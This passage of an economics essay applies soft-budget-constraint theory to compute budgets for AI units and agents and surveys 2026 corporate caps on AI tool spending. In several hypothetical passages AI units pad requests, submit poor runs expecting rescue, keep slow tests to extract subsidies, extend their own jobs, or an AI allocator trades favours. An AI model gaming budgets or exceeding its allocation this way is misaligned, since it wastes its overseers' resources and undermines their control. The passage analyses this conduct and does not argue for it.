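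If the company instead keeps the price at 40 and cuts both requests by the same proportion, the units ask for 96 and 60 hours and get about 62 and 38. There is a queue again, but the company recovers more than 90% of the lost value.

Qian's *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies* (1994) uses this kind of crowding out to explain why a planner might want shortages. In the model, a state bank cannot refuse more money to a bad project once the bank has sunk part of the cost. Households and firms want the same good, and the seller cannot tell them apart. If the price is uncontrolled, bad projects can use the bank's money to outbid households. Too many bad projects then start, and households get too little of the good.

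If the state sets the price below the market level, demand exceeds supply, and buyers with enough money may still be unable to get the good. Maskin and Xu (2001) explain in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* that refinancing does not help the head of a project who cannot buy what the project needs. In the theory they survey, the project head gains from a finished project but would rather have no project than an unfinished one. If he gains as much from finishing as he loses from having to stop halfway, he will start a bad project only if he thinks he has a better than even chance of getting the inputs. A severe enough shortage therefore stops him from starting it.

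Gomulka had proposed that low prices could explain shortage even without soft budgets. In Qian's model, soft budgets are the reason for keeping prices low, so the two explanations no longer compete. It also follows that freeing prices while budgets are still soft may make households worse off.

The shortage hurts buyers who have done nothing wrong, although Maskin and Xu note that consumers may gain on balance because fewer bad projects compete with them for goods. Under rationing, a household that badly needs the good may have no better chance of getting it than one that hardly cares. The shortage also has to last after the bad projects have gone, because starting one would become worthwhile again if the good were easy to get. The price must therefore be low enough that demand from ordinary buyers alone keeps the good scarce.

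A company with a compute pool would have trouble making this work, because a rescued unit can pad its request cheaply. In the example with the price at 40, the soft-budget unit could ask for 192 hours instead of 96. It would then get about 76, and the other unit's share would fall from 38 to 24. The shortage would do little to deter rescued units if they could escape it by asking for more.

The company can also tell its buyers apart, whereas Qian's seller cannot tell a household from a firm. The software that allocates GPUs records which unit made each request, and the finance office knows which units are over budget. The company could therefore reserve part of the pool for units within their budgets, at a price that balances supply and demand among them. Holding the price down for everyone makes sense only if the company can neither refuse rescues nor separate the rescued units from the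 rest.

### What happened when computer users ran out of credits

Organisations have sold computer time to their own members since the 1960s, usually for money that exists only inside the organisation. Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, described an auction in which the price moved with demand. Those in charge could also give users on more important projects higher priority. According to Sutherland, the auction avoided the regular swings in computer use that were common under monthly schemes. Credits that lapse at the end of each month would produce such swings, because users would hurry to spend any they had left.

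In an auction, a user who runs out of credits loses to other bidders, so topping up one user's credits leaves the others with a smaller share. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* uses bidding because users can't be relied on to report honestly how much their tasks are worth, and those who exaggerate tempt the others to do the same. In its example, Alice and Bob bid for shares of a computer system, and Alice receives credits at twice Bob's rate. Suppose she bids 200 credits and he bids 100 for shares of 90 GPUs, which the system divides in proportion to the bids. Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 30. If an administrator then gives Alice another 300 credits and she bids them too, she gets 75 GPUs and Bob's share is halved to 15.

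Many university computer centres charged users in internal credits instead of running auctions. Users called the credits "funny money" because they could buy only computer time and an administrator could refill an account without spending cash. Norman Nielsen raised doubts about such schemes in the title of a 1970 article, *The Allocation of Computer Resources: Is Pricing the Answer?* Refilling an account was easy to defend for night use, when the machine would otherwise have been idle. But a user who could count on a refill also perceived the price as close to zero at busy times, when each hour he used made somebody else wait.

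Advocates of pricing thought the problem was how computer centres set their prices. *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973) argued that too few directors realised they were operating in a marketplace, and that understanding supply and demand would lead to better prices. This advice works if users bear the price, but if an administrator refills their accounts, a more carefully chosen price mostly changes the size of the refill.

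Computer centres also had budgets in real money, and these could be soft for years. Harvard's centre ran up a deficit of $1.6 million in seven years before it gave up its own machines in 1971 and cut its staff by 40 per cent. It then bought computing services from outside suppliers.

In *Incentive Engineering* (1988), Eric Drexler and Mark Miller proposed auctioning each slice of processor time to the software process that bids the most, and they avoided refillable credits. They reasoned that if bidders use real currency and owners are free to add or sell processors, the average price will follow the outside price of processors, because owners can profit by buying machines when the internal price is higher and selling them when it is lower. If a finance office can create credits at will, this link breaks, because a high price may then reflect either generous refills or a shortage of processors.

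Large shared systems revived the idea of internal auctions in the 2000s. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) observed in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* that keeping the machines busy was no longer the main goal in many systems. When demand exceeded supply, someone had to decide whose work came first, and one natural policy was to favour the users who would benefit most. Bids can identify those users only if a high bid costs the bidder something.

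Google tried an internal market of this kind around 2009. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025), which first appeared in 2009, describes an experiment in which teams bid for quotas, or rights to long-term use of computing resources. Starting prices were higher in busy clusters than in quiet ones. Teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones, so prices inside a company can change behaviour. Some teams paid large premiums to stay where they were, which the paper attributes to the engineering cost of moving. That is plausible, but a team that expected someone to replenish its budget might have paid the same premium to avoid a minor inconvenience, and the bids alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

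*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015) describes a system in which purchased quota was a strict cap. Teams bought quota at different priority levels, with high-priority quota costing more, and Borg, Google's cluster manager, rejected any job for which its team had too little quota. Every team also had unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but jobs submitted there might wait a long time for free machines. A team that ran out of purchased quota could therefore keep working on machines nobody else was using, without taking capacity from teams that had paid for it.

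Google encouraged teams to buy only the quota they needed, but many bought more to protect against shortages if their services grew. This resembles the self-protection that Bajt described more than investment hunger. It also shows that a hard cap on use does not make the budget behind it hard. Borg could stop a team from exceeding its quota, but how carefully the team bought quota depended on whether it had other uses for the money and whether it expected to get more. Google responded by overselling the cheaper, low-priority quota, which put some of the hoarded capacity to use.

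Uber's monthly limit on AI tools works differently, because engineers who reach it can ask for more. Engineers do not pay for the tools, so the price has no direct effect on them before or after they reach the limit. Engineers still under the limit have a reason to save only if they might need some of the allowance later in the month. The trouble of asking and the chance of being refused restrain spending beyond the limit.

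## Why funders pay for overruns they said they would refuse

Finance offices often say they will refuse requests to cover an overrun, then pay when a request arrives. Even a funder who calculates carefully and means well may do this, because of a *commitment problem*: the funder gains by promising in advance not to rescue a unit that overspends, but prefers to rescue it once it has overspent.

### A manager who ignores the announcement

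Schaffer (1989), in *The credible-commitment problem in the center-enterprise relationship*, modelled this problem between a planning centre and a state firm. The manager decides whether to make an effort, and the centre then decides whether to cover the firm's loss. The centre most wants the manager to make an effort, but it prefers a costly rescue to no output.

Suppose the firm's output is worth 10 to the centre and a rescue costs 6. The manager gains 5 if the firm produces and loses 2 if he makes an effort. If he makes the effort, he ends up with 3 and the centre with 10. If he doesn't, the firm produces only if the centre rescues it. The centre gets 4 if it pays and nothing if it refuses, so it pays, and the manager ends up with 5.

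If the centre announces beforehand that it will never pay, a manager who thinks ahead ignores it, because the centre will still get 4 by paying later and 0 by refusing. A manager who believed the announcement would make the effort, since 3 is better than nothing. But he would have reason to believe it only if breaking its word reduced the centre's payoff by more than 4.

An AI agent might not think ahead in this way. If it is instructed to expect no top-ups, it may believe the instruction, and then the funder's promise to refuse them would restrain the unit even if the promise was empty. The effect could fade once the agents saw past top-ups in logs or training.

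### A training run that needs a second tranche

Schaffer's manager causes the loss by slacking. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a rescue can also happen when nobody slacks, because people who propose projects know more about them than the lending bank does. They considered soft budget constraints normal and thought that hard ones needed explaining.

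Suppose an AI unit asks for compute to train a new model. A good run finishes on one tranche of compute, which costs 1 (a million credits, say). A poor run needs a second tranche, which also costs 1. Events happen in this order:

1. The unit, which knows whether its run is good or poor, decides whether to submit it.
2. The funder, who cannot tell, decides whether to provide the first tranche.
3. The unit spends the tranche. A good run is now complete. If the run is poor, the funder finds out.
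4. The funder either pays for the second tranche or stops the run and salvages what it can, such as a half-trained model.

Kornai, Maskin and Roland restated the model in 2003 and divided the value of a project into three parts. *R* is the return to the funder, *B* is the benefit the unit keeps for itself, such as prestige or experience, and *E* is the effect on everyone else. The subscript *g* marks a good project, *p* a poor one the unit finishes, and *L* a poor one the funder liquidates.

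| Run | Compute cost | *R* | *B* | *E* | Total value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Poor, stopped | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Poor, finished | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

After the first tranche has gone, a funder who cares about the total pays for the second if

*R*<sub>p</sub> + *B*<sub>p</sub> + *E*<sub>p</sub> − 1 > *R*<sub>L</sub> + *B*<sub>L</sub> + *E*<sub>L</sub>

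Finishing yields 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and stopping yields 0.2, so the funder pays. Yet the run was a bad idea from the beginning, because

*R*<sub>p</sub> + *B*<sub>p</sub> + *E*<sub>p</sub> < 2

When a run costs more than it is worth but stopping it would lose more than finishing it, the funder wishes the unit had never started the run but is right to finish it. For example, a run might have a total value of 1.5 and a full cost of 2. Counting both tranches, finishing loses 0.5 and stopping loses 0.8.

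This funder correctly ignores the first tranche, which it has lost either way, so it isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, although people often describe such decisions as throwing good money after bad. A funder who did commit the fallacy would rescue even more runs, including some that would be better stopped.

Releasing the compute in two parts doesn't solve the problem either. The bank in the model already lends one unit of capital at a time, since a good project needs no more and the bank can always lend again. An AI unit with a poor run counts on its funder having the same chance to provide more.

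### When a unit submits a poor run

A unit with a poor run gains 0.3 if the funder rescues it and loses 0.1 if the funder stops it. With softness *s* as the probability of rescue, the unit submits the run if

0.3*s* − 0.1(1 − *s*) > 0

which means *s* above 0.25. A unit that can work out what the funder will prefer knows that *s* is 1, whatever the funder has announced. But a unit that is unsure needs only a little hope. If the finance office rescued one poor run in three, it would be refusing most requests, and units that knew the odds would still submit every poor run they had.

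This threshold depends on the unit losing something when a run stops. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the threat of termination deters only people whom termination would hurt, and it isn't obvious that an AI unit would be hurt. If the company rewards its agents for finished runs and ignores abandoned ones, *B*<sub>L</sub> is zero and any chance of rescue makes a poor run worth submitting. If the company also rewards them for compute used, the unit benefits even from an abandoned run. It would then submit a poor run knowing that the funder would refuse the second tranche, and the funder would still lose the first.

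The funder may still do well overall. It gains 1.0 from each good run and loses 0.5 on each poor one, so funding every run at least breaks even if a third or more are good. The table shows the totals for ten potential runs.

| Good runs out of ten | Value if units keep poor runs back | Value if the funder accepts and rescues all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |

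In the last row the funder would do better to fund nothing, so the two units with good runs get no compute, even though they have never overrun. This happens because the funder can neither recognise the poor runs nor credibly refuse to rescue them. The damage is easier to overlook in the other rows. With six good runs out of ten, the programme gains 4 and looks like a success, but it would have gained 6 if units had withheld the poor runs.

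### Why kindness makes a budget softer

With these numbers, the funder pays only because it counts the unit's own benefit. A funder who looked only at returns would stop the run, because stopping yields 0.3 and finishing yields 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Similarly, in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a central planner who maximises social welfare, as economists had long assumed planners would, refinances poor projects more readily than a bank that cares only about profit. Maskin and Xu add that a government which also values employment has an even stronger reason to pay.

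A funder doesn't have to be kind to pay for an overrun. If *R*<sub>p</sub> were 1.4, a funder who looked only at returns would get 0.4 from finishing and 0.3 from stopping. It would pay, even though the run would still be worth only 1.7 and cost 2. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's original model is a bank that looks only at returns.

For an AI unit, *B* is whatever reward the company uses to train or select its agents. This reward can make the agents submit poor runs, but the company has little reason to count a reward score as its own gain when deciding whether to fund the second tranche. In the example, leaving *B* out of that decision would be enough to stop the run. A manager would find it harder to leave *B* out if colleagues' careers depended on the run, which is one reason a company might find it easier to refuse agents than people.

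### Threats, fees and reputation

The funder might try to deter poor runs by threatening to punish whoever submits them. Dewatripont and Maskin doubt that this works, because the bank needs the same people to complete the project. A company might have more success with AI agents, since it can give the files to a different model and continue. But the threat of replacement works only if the agents' training or instructions make them act to avoid it.

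The funder could also pay units to withdraw, by offering 0.35 to any unit that returns its tranche after its run is approved but before it uses any compute. A unit with a poor run would accept, since it would get only 0.3 even if a rescue were certain. But a unit with a good run would accept too, because it would get only 0.2 from the run, and the company would lose its good runs. The offer separates the two kinds of unit only if good runs bring their units more than the fee. Even then, Dewatripont and Maskin argue, it would attract dreadful proposals that the bank would otherwise usually detect before spending any capital.

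Refusing one run to deter others looks more promising. In the example, a refusal loses the company 0.3 today, but each poor run it deters later saves 0.5, so deterring one run would more than make up for the loss. A finance office that deals with dozens of units should therefore have good reason to build a reputation for toughness. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, admits that the models assume reputation fails and do not explain why.

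A manager may pay for an overrun she said she would refuse because she would be blamed now for the unfinished run and may have moved on before the savings arrive. Refusing may also fail to deter other units, which may decide that the run she refused was unusually bad. Agents without memory will not learn from a refusal unless someone gives them the record. But a company can put that record in every agent's instructions at once, whereas news of a refusal may take months to reach all the managers in a large organisation. So AI units could be harder or easier to deter than human ones, depending on whether they are given the record.

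### Units with a hold over the funder

In the training example, the unit can't influence the funder's decision, but some units can. Maskin describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could reduce its costs for free but chooses not to, because its weakness will earn it a subsidy.

The testing department could do this if no other unit can test the software. Suppose rewriting its tests would cost nothing and leave it with 10,000 spare credits at the end of the quarter. Without the rewrite it will be 30,000 short, but the company would pay up to 100,000 to keep the releases coming. If the department can bargain for half of that, it receives 50,000 credits, covers the shortfall and has 20,000 left. That is more than the rewrite would leave it, so it keeps the slow tests. Unlike Schaffer's manager, who avoids effort because it is unpleasant, the department turns down an improvement that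 would cost it nothing.

A run may also continue because the unit shares in the decision. Li, whose model Maskin also summarises, proposed that this was why socialist firms had softer budgets than capitalist ones. He assumed that under socialism a project continued if either the bank or the firm wanted it to. In the training example, a funder who looks only at returns would save 0.1 by stopping the poor run, but the unit would lose 0.4. If the unit can also order the run to continue, the funder must compensate it for agreeing to stop. The compensation would exceed the saving, so the run continues. A company creates the same situation when it allows agents to extend their own jobs past the original allocation.

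### Six motives for a rescue

Kornai, Maskin and Roland list six motives that lead funders to rescue an organization: recouping past investment, paternalism, politics, protecting a superior's reputation, spillovers and corruption. They had ministries, governments and banks in mind, and some of the motives apply better than others to funders of compute.

In the training example, the funder has an incentive to recoup its past investment. This incentive doesn't depend on sympathy, so it can arise even if the funder is a program that allocates compute to whatever adds the most value. The second tranche costs 1 and raises the run's value by 1.3, from 0.2 if stopped to 1.5 if finished. But if every processor is busy and a good run is waiting, the program should refuse the rescue, because the same tranche would produce 2.0 in the waiting run. A finance office that looks only at credits may overlook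 the waiting run and pay for the rescue.

Spillovers can be just as strong a motive. Governments rescue banks partly because one failure can bring down others, and a company may depend on an AI unit in a similar way. In the case where the funder leaves out the unit's own benefit, it would stop the run because stopping is worth 0.3 and finishing is worth 0.2. If other departments would gain 0.2 from the finished model, finishing becomes worth 0.4 and the funder pays. Spillovers will matter more as agents come to produce inputs for other agents, since each stoppage will then hold up more work.

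An executive who approved a unit may keep it going because closing it would expose her mistake. This can happen whether people or agents run the unit, since her reputation is at stake either way. An AI allocator would have a similar incentive to fund second tranches if the company rated it by the share of its approved runs that finished.

Governments also rescue firms to prevent unemployment or win votes. This political motive is weaker for an AI unit because agents don't vote or lose wages, though the people who supervise the agents or use their work can still lobby for the unit. Paternalism, Kornai's original explanation, probably matters least, since a finance office is more likely to feel protective of the engineers who built the unit than of the agents.

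A favour may be enough to corrupt an allocator, even one that cannot enjoy a bribe. For example, an agent that controls a queue could move the allocator's own jobs to the front. If the company judged an AI allocator by feedback from the units it served, each approval would improve the allocator's rating, even if neither side had made a deal.

Most of these motives can be added to the model as further things the funder values. Maskin and Xu therefore argue that political explanations of soft budgets are compatible with the commitment problem, and that political motives usually make that problem worse.

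### A rescue as a purchase

A funder may also pay because it is getting what it wants. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) describes subsidies as one side of a bargain. A politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, because the extra workers are likely to support her. The firm's manager does not want to pay their wages, so the politician gives the firm public money, which costs her less than her own money would, and he hires them.

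The same bargain could happen over compute. Suppose an executive has told the board that AI agents will soon handle most customer questions. She wants a support unit to use agents even for questions that a search box answers just as well. The extra work uses 1,000 credits of compute and is worth nothing to the company, but the usage figures are worth 700 credits to her. The top-up comes out of the company's pool, and each credit of it causes her some trouble with the finance office, which she minds only as much as losing 0.3 credits of her own.

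The unit will agree to anything above 1,000 credits. The executive will give up to 2,333, beyond which the trouble outweighs her gain. If they bargain equally well, they settle halfway, at about 1,667. She comes out 200 ahead and the unit 667 ahead, while the company has wasted 1,000 credits of compute. Neither side has hidden anything, and the executive would make the same deal again next quarter, though the accounts may show a unit that overran and a funder who rescued it.

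Maskin observes that commitment is not an issue in a closely related model by Maxim Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, because nothing happens over time that could make the funder regret a promise. He also notes that the bargain is not always wasteful. If the politician's aims are close to what consumers want, the firm may serve them better under her influence than it would by maximising profit. Likewise, the executive's extra agents might help customers, in which case the company would be glad she had paid for them.

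Shleifer and Vishny object that hidden information cannot explain many of the best-known subsidies. Everybody could see which British coal mines were inefficient, yet politicians kept them open. A well-meaning funder who knew a project was bad would never have started it. Shleifer and Vishny accept that hidden information is plausible for new and uncertain projects such as research and development. This suggests that the Dewatripont–Maskin account fits an AI unit that tries out new training methods, while the purchase account is more likely to explain repeated top-ups for routine work whose costs everyone knows.

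### How to tell the two accounts apart

Suppose a company starts running small pilots that reliably reveal poor training runs before the funder releases the first tranche. If Dewatripont and Maskin are right about that company, the funder will reject the poor runs and the rescues will end. If the funder keeps approving runs it knows are poor, it probably gets some other benefit from funding them.

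Records of past rescues can also help distinguish the two accounts. Under the commitment account, rescues should depend on how much more a finished run is worth than a stopped one, so they should go mainly to runs that are nearly complete or have little salvage value. Under the purchase account, they should depend on what the payer gets and what the payment costs her. Shleifer and Vishny show that without bribes, subsidies rise when politicians gain more from extra jobs and fall when public money becomes more costly for them to use. In the compute example, the deal fails once each credit costs the executive more than 0.7. Top-ups that cluster before her presentations to the board would also support the purchase account, unless the presentations are also deadlines for the runs.

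A funder's reaction to savings may reveal more about why it pays for overruns. A funder with a commitment problem is pleased when a unit needs less, but one who is buying activity is not. Shleifer and Vishny cite state firms in French Africa, whose managers sometimes had contracts that rewarded efficiency. When the managers began to lay people off, politicians often cancelled the contracts and ordered the managers to continue as before.

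The effect of giving a unit more independence is harder to interpret. In the compute example, an executive would need to pay the unit only 1,000 credits to run the extra agents if the executive could order it to, but 1,667 if the unit could refuse. Shleifer and Vishny therefore predict that when managers gain control over employment, subsidies rise even as the number of unneeded workers falls. They think this may have happened in Russia in the late 1980s. For a company, higher top-ups after an AI unit gained control of its own work would support their account, but only if the unit had not also gained the right to extend its own runs, because Li's model predicts higher spending in that case too.

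The most direct test is to offer the funder a rule that would make later rescues impossible. The funder in the training example should welcome it, since every poor run the rule deters saves the company 0.5. The executive should resist it, because she would lose a deal worth 200 credits.

*A Political Economy Theory of the Soft Budget Constraint* gives a reason for caution even here. In Robinson and Torvik's model, politicians do have a commitment problem, but they also benefit from it. A politician would like to promise entrepreneurs future money in return for their votes, but they have no reason to believe her. If she supports a project that she will later want to rescue, they can count on the money. A manager who needs a unit's support this year could do the same by approving a training run that will obviously need a second tranche. She would turn down the binding rule, just as the executive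 would, even though she would rescue the run next year for the reason Dewatripont and Maskin described.

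## How compute budgets are softened, and how softness can be measured

A funder can cover an overrun in several ways, and only some of them appear in the accounts as a rescue. A company that counts only top-ups may think its budgets have become harder when its units are getting help in another form.

### Five ways to cover the same overrun

Kornai, Maskin and Roland's 2003 survey describes how governments, banks and others softened the budgets of firms. A government could pay a firm a subsidy or reduce its taxes. A bank could lend it money with little hope of repayment. The firm could run up arrears on its taxes or suppliers' bills. The government could also protect it indirectly, for instance by keeping out competing imports. The table matches each of these with a rough counterpart for compute, but only by analogy.

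| Support for a firm | Counterpart for a unit that buys compute |
|---|---|
| Subsidy | Top-up of credits |
| Tax relief | Waived charge |
| Soft credit | Credits borrowed from next quarter's grant |
| Arrears | Internal bills that the unit leaves unpaid |
| Indirect protection | Discounted price or raised priority |

The testing department used 241,000 credits on a grant of 130,000, and the finance office covered the difference with top-ups visible in the accounts. The office could instead have classed 55,500 of the department's processor-hours as maintenance and charged nothing for them. At two credits an hour, this would have waived the full 111,000-credit overrun, and the accounts would have shown the department exactly on budget. Once the department learned that maintenance was free, it would also have had a reason to call more of its work maintenance.

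An advance on next quarter's grant looks stricter, because the department has to pay it back. If it borrowed 111,000 credits, it would start the next quarter with 19,000, enough for about a week at its usual rate. If the finance office held it to that, the constraint would be hard, and the department would only have moved its spending forward. But if the office kept advancing the missing credits, the debt would reach 222,000 by the end of the second quarter, more than the entire third-quarter grant. Nobody could seriously expect the department to repay that much, so the loan would have become a top-up without anyone deciding to give one.

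Arrears can soften a budget with even less of a decision. If the scheduler keeps running the department's jobs after the department has used up its credits, and the bills go unpaid, the team that runs the compute pool funds the department by default. A supplier that a state firm fails to pay may run short of money and demand payment, but a compute team has less reason to do so if the company pays for its machines and salaries anyway.

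A discount keeps the overrun from appearing. The department used 120,500 processor-hours, so its original grant would have covered them at about 1.08 credits an hour. Raised priority can do the same if urgent jobs normally cost more. Suppose the pool charges two credits an hour for immediate service and one for jobs that wait until processors are free. If the finance office lets the department's one-credit jobs run immediately, the department gets all its hours without waiting and finishes 9,500 credits under budget, while other units wait longer.

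### What happens when a company closes one channel

Suppose the company bans top-ups, and the next quarter the department again overruns by 111,000 credits. The finance office waives 45,000 and advances 66,000 that it will never collect. A chart of top-ups would show a fall from 111,000 to zero, but the department would have used as much compute as before and covered no more of it from its own budget. This can happen without anyone planning it. The person who approves waivers may not know about the advances, and whoever approves each may think the amount is modest.

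A bill can move from one budget to another, as happened at the consulting company Accenture. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports on an internal announcement that took effect on 1 October. For many employees, Accenture now pays centrally for only $29 a month of their use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a project or team must fund the rest. Some employees had been using as much as $1,000 worth of Claude a month.

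Premium accounts include $250 of use a week, and some employees tried to get one so that their projects would not have to pay. An employee who uses $600 of Claude a month costs her project $571 on the ordinary plan. On the premium plan, the same use could cost the project nothing, if it is spread evenly and we ignore the price of the licence. Premium accounts may be hard to get, since one employee complained that the support page appeared to block the upgrade.

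As Tech Times UK points out in *Accenture Workers Face $29 Claude AI Funding Cap* (2026), the $29 cap limits central funding but not necessarily use. Accenture made a similar point to Forbes, calling reports of a firm monthly limit incorrect (quoted in Waterschoot, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, 2026).

Charging projects for Claude could still make budgets harder, since a manager who pays for it has less to spend on other things. But this works only if the manager expects to bear the project's overruns. If a client or another part of Accenture usually covers them, the central AI budget will look disciplined, but the employee's incentives will change little.

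### Why companies overspent on AI in 2026

In 2026 many large companies encouraged their staff to use AI, received much larger bills than they had planned for, and then imposed limits. These are the best-documented recent cases of compute budgets failing to limit spending, but most involve people directing AI agents rather than AI units requesting compute themselves.

An overrun of this kind can have at least three causes: the spenders counted on a rescue, the company misjudged the cost, or management wanted people to spend. Spenders who count on a rescue should cut back once they believe none will come. If the company misjudged the cost, the overrun surprises the spenders too, and a better forecast should prevent the next one. People who spend because the company rewards them for it should cut back when the rewards stop, even if the company would still pay every bill.

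Forecasting was difficult because use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that providers bill for, was growing very fast. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She added that $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers was more than any general manager had planned for. If a company budgets for a whole year at January's rate and its costs then double every two months, the budget will run out after about five months, even if nobody expects a rescue.

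**Uber.** Uber's budget for AI coding tools lasted about four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Growth like that of Bain's clients would explain most of the overrun, and Uber's leaderboards help explain the growth. Deliberate encouragement and a bad forecast therefore explain the overrun reasonably well, and there is no direct evidence that engineers expected extra money.

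Uber then set a limit of $1,500 a month for each tool, covering only agentic coding software such as Claude Code and Cursor, an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). This is looser than many accounts suggest. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), for example, describes the limit as $1,500 a month per employee. An engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month, and one who reaches the limit in Claude Code can switch to Cursor before asking anyone for more.

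Uber also kept paying for the tools after the annual budget ran out. Engineers who noticed could reasonably conclude that next year's budget will not stop their work either.

In August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while reducing its cost per token. He credited engineering changes, such as reusing stored prompts and changing the default model, rather than restrictions on access. Uber also began showing engineers the hourly cost of their use. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Naga did not say whether total use had risen or fallen. It also cites a Bain brief which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450 per cent. Spending would then have risen to 2.75 times its earlier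 level, so a lower cost per token is weak evidence that a budget restrains spending.

Encouragement to use AI is easiest to see at companies that treated use as an achievement. Landymore reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. In *The Pulse*, part of the software industry newsletter Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely describes a leaderboard built by a Meta employee that drew on data from more than 85,000 people and listed the top 250 users. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's published prices, though Meta presumably paid much less.

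Engineers at Meta told Gergely that those at the top of the list produced throwaway work. Microsoft had a similar dashboard, and an engineer there who worried about seeming to use too little AI admitted asking an AI tool questions that the documentation already answered and prototyping features only to discard them. Such a person would probably stop doing this if the dashboard disappeared, whatever the finance office did about overruns.

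Meta took its leaderboard down shortly after the press reported on it, and Amazon dropped its own. In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was reining in spending on AI tools and that AT&T, Uber and Walmart were also capping use. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company had wanted the extra use all along, because records of people working with AI can help train its next coding model. If so, Meta was buying activity from its staff, much as Shleifer and Vishny's politician buys jobs from a firm. But this is a guess, and an employee's side project could have got out of hand without any such plan.

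Gergely reports that engineers at Salesforce could see a minimum expected spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. There were also monthly maximums of $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some engineering groups later had the maximums removed. The constraint was soft by design, because an engineer who knows about the button has no reason to plan within the maximum. However, the minimum probably did more to raise spending.

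Many engineers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed each month for 5 per cent above the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80 per cent in a year, even if the work stayed the same.

By November, Salesforce was setting monthly token budgets of $100 to $1,000, depending on role, for staff in sales, customer success and services. A pilot team stayed under budget, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). A hard budget should have this effect, but so would a generous one. It would help to know whether the team thought it could get more.

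**Citi.** 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* drew on leaked messages from several companies, one of which had seen its AI spending triple to more than $15 million a month. Nolan (2026), in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, summarises what 404 Media found at Citi. The bank's problem began in June, when it moved from a flat subscription to paying for use. It first urged staff to choose cheaper models, and on 24 June it switched off three expensive ones: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

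Employees had formed their habits when an extra question cost the bank nothing, so habit can explain their spending even if they never expected a bailout. Citi also pooled its credits across the whole organisation, which weakens the effect of a price even if the total is fixed. If 10,000 people share a pool equally, someone who uses another 100 credits loses only a hundredth of a credit herself. Her incentive to save credits is almost as weak as it would be in a unit with a fully soft budget, even though nobody adds credits to the pool. Giving each team its own share would change that incentive, but more refusals by the finance office would not.

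Switching off the models was a hard limit on one kind of use. It did not by itself limit total spending, because employees could still run up costs by asking the remaining models more questions.

The clearest hints of soft budgets come from companies that Gergely does not name. In spring 2026, Gergely talked to people at 15 businesses for a later issue of *The Pulse*. A director at an information technology company said it had raised its spending limits several times in April alone. Staff were using expensive settings even for trivial tasks, and when some people pointed this out, leadership replied that budget was not the concern for now. A team there would have good reason to expect another increase.

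At a finance company with about 2,000 employees, a planned limit of $100 per user ran out within three to five working days, a rate of roughly $400 to $700 a month. The vice-president for AI said the company was adjusting its estimates as it went and would have to go much higher for important uses. The company was also arranging a shared pool of extra spending for heavy users of Cursor. The original limit looks like a bad forecast, but users also learned from each increase that using up a limit leads to a higher one.

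About half of Gergely's respondents said their companies had decided not to curb spending, so their larger bills may have been planned. At the other extreme, a games studio with about 5,000 employees had a budget hard enough to prevent the spending altogether. It had not introduced Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive. Gergely's sample is small and anonymous, so it shows how varied companies were but is weak evidence of how common each approach was.

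A follow-up in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* found that several companies had reduced their spending after trying methods such as cheaper models, automatic routing of simple requests and monthly limits per developer. In November, PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026) named Apple as the latest large company to limit what each employee can spend. These companies paid outside providers in real money, so they had a stronger reason to react than a finance office that issues internal credits would have.

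At Shopify, an e-commerce company, software cuts off an employee's access if their spending spikes within a day, and the employee can restore it if the spike was deliberate. This is a very soft budget, but it catches agents that have run out of control. Shopify's head of engineering also talks to the biggest spenders about what they are doing. Having to explain a large bill to him may restrain waste, even though the company is willing to pay.

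Agents occasionally ran up bills by accident. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes one that did so over a weekend. The software failures that Khan catalogued were also accidental.

The size of a bill is also a poor guide to softness. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than Uber's monthly limit for one tool. But the researchers' budgets were still hard if OpenAI had planned for this spending and would have refused to pay more. A team that spends only $100 a month can have a fully soft budget.

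### Five indicators of softness

To measure softness, a company needs records of what happened when units reached their limits and some evidence of what the units expected to happen. Kornai, Maskin and Roland's survey includes a table of indicators for firms, and a company can adapt their approach for compute budgets.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | Sign of a soft budget |
|---|---|---|
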